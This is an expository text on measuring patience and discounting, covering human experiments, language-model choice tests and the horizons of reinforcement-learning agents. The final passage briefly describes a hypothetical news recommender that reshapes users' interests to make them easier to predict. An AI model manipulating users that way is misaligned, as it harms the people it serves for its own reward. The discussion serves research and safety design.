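The premium and the area both reflect the curvature of utility as well as discounting. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility*, isolate discounting by comparing periods in which the same weekly amount is paid. Suppose somebody is indifferent between receiving an extra $10 a week in weeks 1 to 30 and receiving it in weeks 31 to 65. The first 30 weeks then carry as much total weight for this person as the next 35.

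To see why utility drops out, let an option pay α in every week of a set A and a smaller amount β in all other weeks. Write C(A) for the total discount weight of the weeks in A. With separable preferences, the value of this option minus the value of the same payments arranged around a set B is

(C(A) − C(B)) · (u(α) − u(β)).

The second factor is positive for any utility function that rises with the amount, so the choice depends only on which set of weeks has more weight. For example, an exponential agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.99 splits a year into two equally good parts after about 22.6 weeks, whatever its utility function.

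The method first finds the week that splits the year into two equally good parts, then splits each half in the same way, and finally splits the first and last quarters. This gives the dates by which the agent has passed 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 of the year's total weight. Joining these points estimates the discount function without assuming that it is exponential or hyperbolic.

Attema and colleagues tried this on 104 students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 97. The students chose from lists, and one randomly drawn student in each of the five sessions received the payments from one of their choices by bank transfer. On average, the midpoint of the year came after 24.5 weeks, compared with 26 for someone who does not discount. The quarter points came after 11.5 and 37.8 weeks, compared with 13 and 39.

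The same students also went through a conventional procedure. They said how much money at a later date would be as good as €90 in week 3, and their answers about 20 gambles provided an estimate of their utility functions. Both methods implied an average discount rate of 35 per cent a year. But the correlation between students' impatience under the two methods was only about 0.25, so the matching averages are weak evidence that the methods would rank two particular students in the same order. Measured impatience was also related to the curvature of a student's utility under the conventional method but not under the direct one.

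The midpoints can rank agents without reducing each to a single number. Webb's midpoint result implies that if Ben's midpoint is no later than Ann's for every stretch of time, Ann is more patient in the ratio order. This ranking may contradict the required-premium test. The square-root agent with a discount factor of 0.5 needs a larger premium than the linear agent with a factor of 0.4, but the direct method would rank the square-root agent as more patient because its weights fall more slowly. The direct method is right for comparing discounting alone, and the premium test is right for determining who will wait for a single reward.

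The direct method assumes separable preferences, meaning that the weight of a week doesn't depend on what arrives in other weeks. One of the experiment's two checks rejected this assumption. The method also assumes that the weights are the same for small and large payments, and it suits outcomes that recur often. The premium test avoids these restrictions because each option contains only one reward. The area avoids them too, as long as we treat it as a summary of choices about one amount. Reading the curve as a discount function, however, requires separable preferences and linear utility.

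### Noisy choices

Few agents answer the same question the same way every time, and titration is sensitive to mistakes. Suppose Ann needs 126 in six months to give up 100 now. If she mistakenly turns down 150 in six months, every later offer will be above 150, and so will the estimate.

A safer design repeats each choice and mixes up the order. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to how often a participant chose to wait as the later amount rose. The indifference point is the later amount at which the agent waits half the time. People may remember their earlier answers, but a software agent can face the same question in many fresh runs.

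We should compare these indifference points rather than how often each agent waits for a particular offer. If Ann waits for 130 in 95 per cent of trials and Ben in 70 per cent, both prefer to wait on balance, and Ben's lower rate may only mean that he chooses less consistently.

One clear disagreement is enough to refute a ranking. Suppose Ann and Ben each face the same offer 20 times, and we count 15 or more choices of one option as a clear preference. An agent with no preference has a 2.1 per cent chance of choosing the later reward at least 15 times. If Ben clearly prefers to wait and Ann clearly prefers the earlier reward, we can reject the claim that Ben is more delay averse. With ten different offers, however, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 19 per cent. Requiring at least 17 choices out of 20 lowers that chance to about 1 per cent.

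Confirming a ranking is harder, because the ranking must hold for every amount and every pair of dates. Exact answers settle the comparison for some untested amounts. For example, if Ben needs 140 to give up 100 and Ann needs only 132 to give up 110, with the same dates, Ben needs more than Ann for every amount between 100 and 110. But no finite set of choices can rule out a reversal of the ranking beyond the largest amount or the longest delay tested.

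Economists face the same problem when they ask whether one income distribution is better than another at every level of income. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, explain that what a test can establish depends on which hypothesis it tries to reject. If it tries to reject the hypothesis that the ranking holds, it can refute the ranking, but a failure to reject doesn't establish it. A test can establish the ranking by rejecting the hypothesis that it doesn't hold.

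The second kind of test requires a clear difference at every point. We divide each difference between the agents' premiums by its standard error and look at the smallest result. In the table, Ben's premium exceeds Ann's by 11, 16, 16 and 7 percentage points for delays of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If each difference has a standard error of 4 points, the smallest result is 7/4 = 1.75, just above 1.64, the usual threshold for a 5 per cent chance of error. We can therefore conclude that Ben's premium is larger at all four delays. If the standard error were 5 points, the smallest result would be 1.4, which is too low to support that conclusion.

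At 24 months, Ann's premium is 45 points larger. If the standard error there is 15, that difference is also clear, and we call the agents incomparable. This verdict requires a clear difference in each direction, with a stricter threshold if we searched many points for such differences.

If Ben's premium is clearly larger at some points but we can't tell whose is larger at the others, we have ruled out that Ben is more patient but have not shown that Ann is. We can collect more choices at the unclear points, or claim a ranking over a narrower range and confirm it with new data. Davidson and Duclos prove that even large samples cannot establish a ranking over the whole range of two continuous distributions, because the tails contain too little information. Very short delays pose a similar problem. If both agents' premiums shrink to zero as the delay does, the difference between them eventually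 becomes too small to detect.

Some researchers discard participants whose answers look inconsistent. *You Cannot be Partially Pregnant*, for example, excluded anyone who valued a reward more after a longer delay than after a shorter one. A test of patience should not exclude such participants automatically, because an agent may really prefer a later date. Repeating the choice will show whether the answer was a mistake.

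### What else can look like impatience

An agent may take the earlier reward because it doubts that the later one will come. Suppose an agent with linear utility and a discount factor of 0.95 believes that a promised reward has a 10 per cent chance of not being paid for each period it waits. It values 100 next period at 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 85.5, so it requires a premium of 17 per cent to wait, instead of the 5 per cent it would require if payment were certain. An equally patient agent that trusts the experimenter would seem far more patient. Attema and colleagues excluded seven students for erratic answers, and at least two of them had ignored all future payments because they had no bank account.

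Cheung advises making both rewards equally credible, safe and easy to collect. This is hardest when the earlier reward is immediate, so many experimenters postpone both. But the test then can't detect a special preference for immediate reward, so a quasi-hyperbolic agent looks exponential.

Borrowing and lending create a different problem. If both agents can do so freely at 5 per cent per period, each should take 100 now over anything below 105 next period and wait for anything above it, because the market lets them move the money to any date. The test will find no difference, however much their patience differs. If one agent can borrow at 5 per cent and the other only at 20, the test will compare their access to credit. Ericson and Noor make the general point that the choices of people who use outside credit this way should reveal the interest rate they face. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues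 (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, therefore distinguish studies of money from studies of dated consumption or effort. Rewards that the agent must use up on arrival avoid the problem.

The size of the reward also affects people's answers. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, 89 people discounted £10,000 much less than £200. Their areas under the curve for the two amounts had a correlation of 0.54. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, nearly a third of pairs of people would switch order between the two amounts, partly because of noise. Both agents should therefore face the same amounts, and a ranking based on small rewards should not be extended to large ones without testing those too.

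The rewards on offer also affect how patient people appear. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, used the direct method with a representative French sample and found median discount rates of 6.5 per cent for money and 2.2 per cent for health. Cubitt, McDonald and Read (2018), in *Time Matters Less When Outcomes Differ*, found that people were much more averse to delay when choosing between a pen today and the same pen in 60 days than when the two options were different goods, such as chocolates and a pen. One of their explanations is that people pay less attention to timing when the options also differ in other ways.

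Cubitt and colleagues measured this aversion by asking how much money, paid after both dates, would make a person accept the less preferred option. The method works for goods that cannot be divided, but it does not by itself rank two people, because someone who values money twice as much will ask for about half the compensation for the same dislike of delay.

How a question is asked can also change the answer. *Side Effects in Time Discounting Procedures* varied the wording of the scenario and whether the sooner or the later option stayed fixed, and concluded that people treat the fixed option as their reference point. Participants also discounted gains more steeply than losses. If one agent names the sum it would accept now instead of a later reward, and the other names the extra amount it would need in order to wait, a difference in their answers may come entirely from the questions. The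 experimenter should ask both agents both versions and rank the agents only if the same one is more patient in each.

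## What choice tests show about language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts. It suits the required-premium test well because an experimenter can give it the same offer in thousands of separate runs, with no memory of earlier offers. Only one of the studies below publishes figures that rank models without a discounting formula. Most of the others report fitted parameters, and several found that whether a model looks patient depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options.

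### Implied interest rates for sixteen models

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 at one month and from $111 to $250 at five years. Each model saw 240 offers 20 times each, half the time with the options in reverse order, and so made 4,800 choices.

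Fish and colleagues summarise these choices as an annual interest rate. An agent with a rate of 5 per cent takes the $100 over anything below $105.13 in a year and waits for anything above it, so a graph of its choices is a sharp step. The researchers plot how often the model waits at each offer and pick the rate whose step has the smallest area between it and the model's curve.

At a single delay, this procedure needs no theory of discounting. Suppose the model waits more often as the later sum rises, and let p be the fraction of the time it waits at the threshold. If we raise the threshold slightly, the step now predicts that the model takes the $100 at offers between the old and new thresholds. This adds an area proportional to p and removes one proportional to 1 − p, so the best threshold is the offer at which p is one half, which is the model's indifference point. Converting it to an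 annual rate only changes the units. But fitting one rate to all four delays assumes exponential discounting.

| Implied annual rate, per cent | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
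| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The last five models in the table are in the same order at every delay, apart from one tie. The first two have almost the same overall rate but are incomparable. When the choice is between $100 now and $101.50 in a month, Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually waits and Gemini 3 Pro Preview usually takes the $100. When the choice is between $100 now and $170 in five years, they usually do the opposite. Fish and colleagues call Gemini 3 Pro Preview the least patient of the sixteen models, which is true at every delay except five years.

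Of the 120 pairs among the sixteen models, 80 have rates in a consistent order at all four delays, if we allow ties. In the other 40, the order reverses between delays. Some of these results depend on very small differences. For example, the thresholds for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus differ by about 3 cents at one month, where the offers were 10 cents apart, and by 42 cents at one year, where the offers were a dollar apart. The gap is wider than the spacing of the offers only at five years, where the thresholds are about $128 and $134. The published rates have no standard errors, so we can't tell how many of the 80 consistent orderings would hold if the experiment were repeated.

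A reliability score shows how closely a model's choices follow a step. It equals 1 minus the smallest area as a share of the largest possible area. Scores range from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5. A model that chose at random would score 0.5, because a flat line at one half is equally far from every step. The overall score also falls when a model is consistent at each delay but does not discount exponentially. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scores at least 0.89 at every delay but 0.84 overall, partly because no single rate can match both 24.8 and 9.0 per cent.

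Differences in arithmetic ability explain little of this. In a competence check, the prompt also stated an annual rate that the user wanted the model to apply, and the offers were close to the resulting threshold. Fifteen of the models took this check and chose correctly in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. The user's name also had little effect. In an experiment with six models and 36 names, the choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates.

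The rankings apply only to choices where the earlier reward is $100 received now. They may not hold for $10,000, or when both rewards come in the future. The models also ran under different settings, with extended reasoning off for the Claude models and on for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

### The shape of the curve

Nine of the sixteen models had their highest rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that these models' answers may include a fixed amount for the bother of waiting at all, such as keeping track of a payment. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers fit this idea well. A charge of $1 for waiting at all, plus 95 cents per month, would give required premiums of $1.95, $6.70, $12.40 and $58 at the four delays. The premiums implied by its rates are $2.09, $6.40, $12.75 and $56.83.

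In one reply, the same model turned down $105 in a month on the grounds that the effort of waiting would cost most users more than $5. The reply also cited the risk that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money. The prompt did not guarantee payment, so part of the premium may cover doubt about being paid.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o's choices. They also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had discount curves closer to a hyperbola. This result is about the shape of the curves, not how much the models discount, so it does not show which models are more patient.

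*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test for hyperbolic discounting that does not require fitting a discount curve. A model counts as a hyperbolic discounter if it chooses a smaller immediate reward over a larger, later one, but prefers the larger one when both are far in the future. This pattern shows decreasing impatience, but it does not show which of two models is more patient.

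### Opposite verdicts on the same model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 fixed choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The scoring assumes linear utility and a hyperbolic discount function with rate k per day, so the premium required for waiting, as a fraction of the smaller sum, is k times the number of days.

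| | Fitted k | Premium for a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 7.5% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 39% |
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 75% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are open models from Alibaba with about four and eight billion parameters. By this measure, every model was far more patient than the human controls, but the questionnaire could not distinguish three of them from one another.

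All respondents answer the same 27 questions, so we could also compare two models by checking whether one waits on every question where the other does. This would test delay aversion on dated rewards over the 27 offers, without a discount function. We can't get this from the fitted rates, because two models with different k may each wait on a question where the other does not.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later sum in each question, up to twenty times the immediate one, until the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions. The indifference points implied a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. The model's estimated rate was therefore above the human rate, although it had been a fifth of the human rate on the questionnaire.

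In an older study, *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) also found models to be less patient than people. They offered models a choice between a smaller sum at once and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They repeated each choice 100 times, found the immediate sum at which the model chose to wait half the time, and fitted a hyperbolic curve to these sums. All the models that passed a basic consistency check discounted more steeply than people do.

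The two studies used different models, delays and amounts, any of which might explain their disagreement. The contrast within Qwen3-4B is more informative because only the method of estimating its discount rate changed. Ross and colleagues' method yields indifference points at each delay, which could be used to rank agents without assuming a discounting formula, but they compare models with people using the fitted k.

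### Reasoning step by step

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two Qwen models. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions, down from 26, because it often kept taking the immediate sum however large the later one became. For example, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, even though it had cited inflation as a reason when the later sum was $85. Qwen3-8B changed its answer on 12 questions, up from 8.

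The smaller model's mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 with reasoning, which misleadingly suggests that the model became more patient. The mean leaves out every question on which the model never switched, including those where it refused twenty times the immediate sum. A question-by-question comparison would count these refusals as very large or infinite premiums, and the model would look less patient on those questions.

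Rios-Sialer and colleagues also describe the larger model as paradoxically patient when it reasons. The clearest evidence is that, when told to answer as a heroin patient, it chose the later reward on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In one reply, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Without the heroin prompt, reasoning left its mean k almost unchanged, at 0.086 compared with 0.084.

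In another example, the smaller model took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but waited when the later amount was $925. Any agent with an exact indifference point would flip over one dollar at that point, so the flip is not a problem in itself, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat such flips as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference. The more troubling result is that the model wrote nearly the same argument for the $47 both times, so its written reasoning did not explain its choice.

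### When a larger premium does not help

A premium test works only if a larger later reward makes the agent more willing to wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, examined this in several small open models. A typical choice was $11 today or $25 in seven days. They fitted the probability of waiting with the formula

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))),

where d is the delay and r is the premium. The model is indifferent when the sum in the inner brackets is zero, so its required premium is −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. If longer delays discourage waiting and larger premiums encourage it, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the required premium rises with delay.

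Qwen3-4B's fitted surface implies that it required a smaller premium for a longer wait, contrary to this pattern. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with and without its reasoning mode, although turning that mode on changed the premiums it required. Most of the other fitted surfaces did not rise and fall as discounting predicts.

The choice of offers may have contributed to these odd results. One set combined seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, with six pairs of dates. The premium in this set rises with the stakes, from 17 to 43 per cent, so a model that responds to the size of the reward may seem to respond to the premium. Even the worst offer, $7 in 42 days instead of $6 today, returns about 280 per cent a year, so a model that discounts at 5 per cent a year would always wait. The other set includes much smaller premiums, such as $55 later instead of $54 today, with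 delays of up to 180 days.

We can therefore use the published surfaces to rank models only by their fitted coefficients, and some models' coefficients have the wrong sign. We could learn more from the original choices. All the models faced the same offers, so we could look for offers where one model clearly waits and another clearly does not, including offers where both dates are in the future.

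### Deadlines and the order of the options

Some mistakes have nothing to do with patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 prompts about an investment that would pay either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most of the prompts set a time horizon, between one month and 50 years. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time, so even a perfectly patient agent should have taken it.

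Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model studied most closely, chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time under these deadlines. It nearly always picked whichever option came first, so the even split doesn't mean it was undecided. With a deadline of two years, reversing the order reversed its choice in every pair of prompts. The original Qwen3-4B made a different mistake, choosing the ten-year option 82 per cent of the time under the same deadline.

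The large commercial models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 all chose the six-month option at least 95 per cent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models simply choose the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years. The experiment can't test this, because the larger sum also arrives at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would give the same answers. Moving the payout to seven years, for example, would separate the two explanations.

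Prompts without a deadline come closer to testing patience. The table shows how often five models chose the ten-year option, depending on which option was presented first.

| Chose the ten-year option, per cent | Six-month option first | Ten-year option first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 | 88 |
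| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92 | 100 | 96 |

The first two models mostly chose whichever option was listed second, so we can't infer a preference for either date from these prompts, even though their averages look like a mild willingness to wait. The other three, including the Qwen model that failed the deadline test, usually chose the ten-year option in both orders.

The results still do not show whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 is more patient. When the delayed sum was $100,000, Claude Opus 4.7 waited 81 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 waited 62.5 per cent. Both always waited for the larger sums. On balance, then, both models prefer to wait for five times the money, so their indifference points lie below $100,000, and either model could have the lower one. GPT-5.4 may have waited less often only because it chooses less consistently, as happens with noisy human choices. Offers of $30,000,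 $50,000 and $70,000 would compare them better.

Order effects also matter for Fish and colleagues' results. They reversed the options in half of their trials, so a model that always chose the second option would wait half the time at every offer and have a reliability of 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.98, so the order of the options can have had little effect on its choices. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored only 0.68 at five years, perhaps partly because it tends to choose the second option.

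The framing of the choice can also affect a model's answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues presented the investment in eight ways, for instance as a personal choice or as a committee's decision. For some models, the share of ten-year choices differed by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while for others it barely changed.

### Making a model more or less patient

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether an instruction can shift a model's choices. They gave twelve models lists of eight choices between small sums paid at two dates, such as one week and four weeks from now. The model had to name the first choice in the list where it would take the later payment. The prompt told the model to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others.

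The effect was the difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions. The factors could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it. Most of the other models hardly responded, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. No model changed its choices when the prompt placed it in Iran, Europe or the United States.

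A switching point on such a list is an indifference point, so it can be used to rank models by patience over that wait without a discount function. But if a model reports only its first switch, the result doesn't reveal whether it would switch back on a later question. Some of the twelve models gave the same number every time, which might reflect a stable preference or a fixed reply to the format. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same list.

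Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They found a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term answers. Adding this direction at layer 22 as the model ran multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting it moved the model's writing towards urgent, short-term measures. The text got worse when the added vector was too large.

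Their result shows that the preference is adjustable, but the odds of a long-term completion do not measure how much the required premium changed. To find out, one could repeat the premium test at several vector strengths and compare the altered versions with the original as if they were different agents.

Tak and colleagues tried to shift language models' choices by inducing sadness, either with a prompt or with an added vector. Sadness tends to make people less willing to wait. Neither method reliably produced the normal pattern, in which models wait more often when the premium per day of delay is higher. When a model's choices already vary irregularly with the premium, a change in how often it waits is weak evidence that its patience has changed.

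### Whose patience is it?

Someone who takes $100 now can spend it, but the models in these experiments receive nothing. A model's choice may reflect its own patience, its view of what would suit the user, or a rule about money learned from human writing.

Fish and colleagues explicitly asked models to choose on a user's behalf. Fourteen of the sixteen models had overall discount rates between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent, close to ordinary interest rates. A good adviser would apply the market rate for any user who can save and borrow freely, so the models may just be estimating that rate. GPT-5's discount rates fit this explanation well because they stay near 5 per cent at all four delays.

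The competence check supports the same conclusion, because the models apply a rate almost perfectly once the user states one. The rates in the table are therefore defaults for a user who has expressed no preference, and they are little evidence of a preference for early or late rewards that persists against instructions. A further test could leave the user's wishes unstated but mention that the user's savings account pays 10 per cent. If the model's threshold moved to about 10 per cent, its original answer probably reflected an assumed interest rate.

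A model can choose differently when it answers for itself than when it advises someone else. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4 either to play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, or to advise one. Its attitude to losses changed in different ways under the two instructions. They studied risk and loss, not delay, but their result is a good reason to test both versions before treating a model's advice about waiting as its own preference.

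Mazeika and colleagues came closer to asking about the model itself, since they had it compare pairs of outcomes and report which it would prefer. But the answer may not describe the model, even when the question addresses it as "you". Mazyaki and colleagues found that DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini made future-oriented choices when told to act as an AI. Those choices could reflect the models' own dispositions or their idea of how an AI ought to choose.

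The heroin prompts are the clearest example of a borrowed human norm. In the questionnaire without written reasoning, the prompt raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the roughly twofold difference between real patients and controls. When the larger model reasoned first, it wrote about recovery and usually chose to wait. It seems to have followed a story about how a patient in treatment should behave. Ross and colleagues also warn that the original experiments may have been in the models' training data and that models may repeat familiar answers. This risk applies to any widely used questionnaire.

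For some purposes, it doesn't matter whose patience the test measures. A company that wants a model to choose payment dates for its customers needs to know which dates the model will pick under the company's instructions. The company can use the ordering on dated rewards for this, because the ordering refers only to choices, not the reasons for them. It then ranks each model together with a particular prompt and settings, so a different prompt or a new version of the model calls for a new test. The overall rate in Fish and colleagues' experiment was 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 5.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. The newest models in any of these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, already have successors.

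To learn whether a model has a time preference of its own, the experimenter should vary the recipient, the interest rate and the user's stated wishes while keeping the offers the same. If the model required the same premium throughout, that would be better evidence than any single rate. The test would still rely on the assumption, which Ross and colleagues make in their own experiments, that models would do what they say they would. A study by Yuan Deng and colleagues, cited by Fish and colleagues, comes a little closer to testing action by having two models play Rubinstein's bargaining game.

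## Inferring an agent's time horizon from how it acts in an environment

The language models in the choice tests said which payment they would take but received nothing. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and learns by trial and error which actions bring more of them. Its designer usually sets a training discount factor, γ, and we can observe whether the trained agent gives up early reward for later reward. Researchers often summarize this behavior as the agent's horizon, but use that word for several different quantities.

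### What a horizon can measure

The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. For an exponential agent, the fraction left after H steps is γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps, the smallest H for which 0.99^H ≤ 0.05. A common rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), gives only 100 steps. That figure is the sum of all the discount weights, and 37 per cent of the total weight falls after step 100. A reported effective horizon therefore means little unless its definition is also given.

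Search depth is how many steps an agent looks ahead when it plans. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that simulates the next 15 steps in a learned model of its world and discounts with a factor of 0.995. Those steps carry only 7 per cent of the total discount weight. An agent of this type uses a learned estimate of the reward that comes later, so its search can be short even if it values distant rewards.

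Work on language models uses "horizon" in two further ways. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines a model's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead its internal computations reach before it writes, and finds that this depends on the task. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) defines an "effective action horizon" as the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that an agent generates in an episode, which determines how much the agent costs to run. Neither quantity measures how an agent trades early reward for later reward.

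AI evaluators also use "time horizon" to mean the length of the tasks a system can complete, usually measured in hours of skilled human work. This is a measure of ability, which can vary independently of patience. For example, a system that can finish a day-long project may still take a small reward now over a larger one later.

### What training leaves behind

Knowing the exact discount factor γ used in training isn't enough to predict an agent's behaviour. Many discount factors may favour the same policy in the training environments. If waiting is best there for every γ above 0.6, agents trained with 0.7 and 0.99 may learn identical policies, and then no test can tell them apart.

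Training may also never offer a choice between early and late reward. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), designers typically set the discount factor γ to 1 for language agents that receive a single, checkable reward at the end of each episode. Such an agent earns the same for a correct answer after 5 steps as after 50. It learns only to get the answer right, even though a factor of 1 would normally mean that an agent doesn't mind delay. Its training also gives it no reason to care about later episodes.

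An agent trained only on immediate reward can still behave as if it cared about the future. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that optimises each step only for that step's reward, but the reward includes an overseer's approval, which reflects what the overseer expects to happen later. If the overseer approves of giving up 1 now for 3 next week, the agent will learn to do it. The agent's choices would then reflect the overseer's patience.

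### One environment gives an interval

The simplest way to infer a discount factor is to build an environment where the best policy changes at a known threshold. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) does this for an agent that knows its environment and plans by sampling possible futures. At each step, the agent can take a reward of 4. If it instead chooses another action six times in a row, it gets nothing for the first five steps and 1,000 on the sixth.

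The experiment ran for 200 steps at each γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in increments of 0.1. The agent kept taking the reward of 4 when γ was 0.4 or lower, collecting 792, and went for the reward of 1,000 each time when γ was 0.6 or higher, collecting 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two.

Suppose we see only such an agent's behaviour. If it collects the 1,000 every time, its γ could be anything from 0.6 to 1, and possibly a little lower. By the rule of thumb, its horizon is somewhere between 2.5 steps and infinity.

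The threshold also depends on how well the agent plans. With the rewards Lamont and colleagues used, an exact planner would switch to the patient policy at a discount factor of about 0.36, but their agent wavered at 0.5. At that factor the patient policy is worth 31.7 and the other 8, although they suggest that the agent wavered because the two values are similar. An observer who assumed exact planning would see the agent with γ = 0.4 take the 4 and wrongly conclude that its γ was below 0.36.

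Hyperbolic discounting caused a different problem. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, but it kept putting this off until the run ended. It acted exactly like an agent that never meant to go for the 1,000, and the difference was visible only in its recorded plans. This result, too, is probably due in part to the planner or the code, because the agent became more far-sighted at higher settings, whereas in the published formula higher settings mean heavier discounting.

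An agent's horizon can also change as it ages. Lamont and colleagues tried a discount function that depends on the time since the agent started, so that the same delay matters less and less. This agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps, then sometimes went for the reward of 1,000, and by the end went for it every time. A test in the first half of the run would have given the opposite result from a test at the end.

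A more recent experiment also found a sharp switch. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that values only reward with one that also values information, at discount factors (γ) of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. In a task called Tiger, both succeed at least 99 per cent of the time at every γ, so success there can't be used to infer γ. In two tasks that call for several observations before acting, the planners behave alike at 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.99, the information-valuing planner succeeds more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other, which is similar to its advantage at 1, where there is no discounting. These two tasks can therefore help distinguish a γ of 0.95 from 0.99, but not 0.99 from 1.

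### Narrowing the interval

We can narrow the interval by testing the agent in several environments with different thresholds. In each one, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward R after N steps. An agent that discounts exponentially, plans exactly and values reward linearly waits if γ is above (1/R)^(1/N). The table gives this threshold for a wait of 10 steps.

| Reward after 10 steps | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
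|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for γ | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| Horizon at the threshold, 1/(1 − γ) | 15 | 25 | 55 | 105 |

If the agent waits for a reward of 1.5 but not for one of 1.2, its γ is between 0.960 and 0.982, and its horizon is between 25 and 55 steps. Testing a reward of 1.35 would narrow this range further. Each environment serves as one question from the required-premium test, with the agent's action as the answer.

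If a single discount factor γ explains the agent's choices, the intervals for γ inferred from different waits should overlap. Suppose the agent waits 10 steps for a reward of 1.2 rather than take 1 now, which puts γ above 0.982, but won't wait 50 steps for 3, which puts γ below 0.978. No single factor fits both choices. The agent may not discount exponentially, or it may look only 20 steps ahead and never notice the 3.

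Raising the later reward helps to tell these explanations apart. An agent that notices the reward but discounts it should wait once the reward is large enough, while an agent that can't see 50 steps ahead won't wait even for a reward of 1,000. It also helps to add an environment in which the agent gives up nothing by waiting for the later reward. If an agent misses the reward there, it lacks the ability to get it, and its failure to wait in other environments is little evidence about its patience.

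To rank two agents, we can give both the same battery and compare their choices directly, as in the required-premium test, without estimating γ.

### Testing agents that are meant to be myopic

Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore the future. For example, a program that recommends news could change its users' interests to make them easier to predict. The benefit would come only later, so a myopic program would have no incentive to do this.

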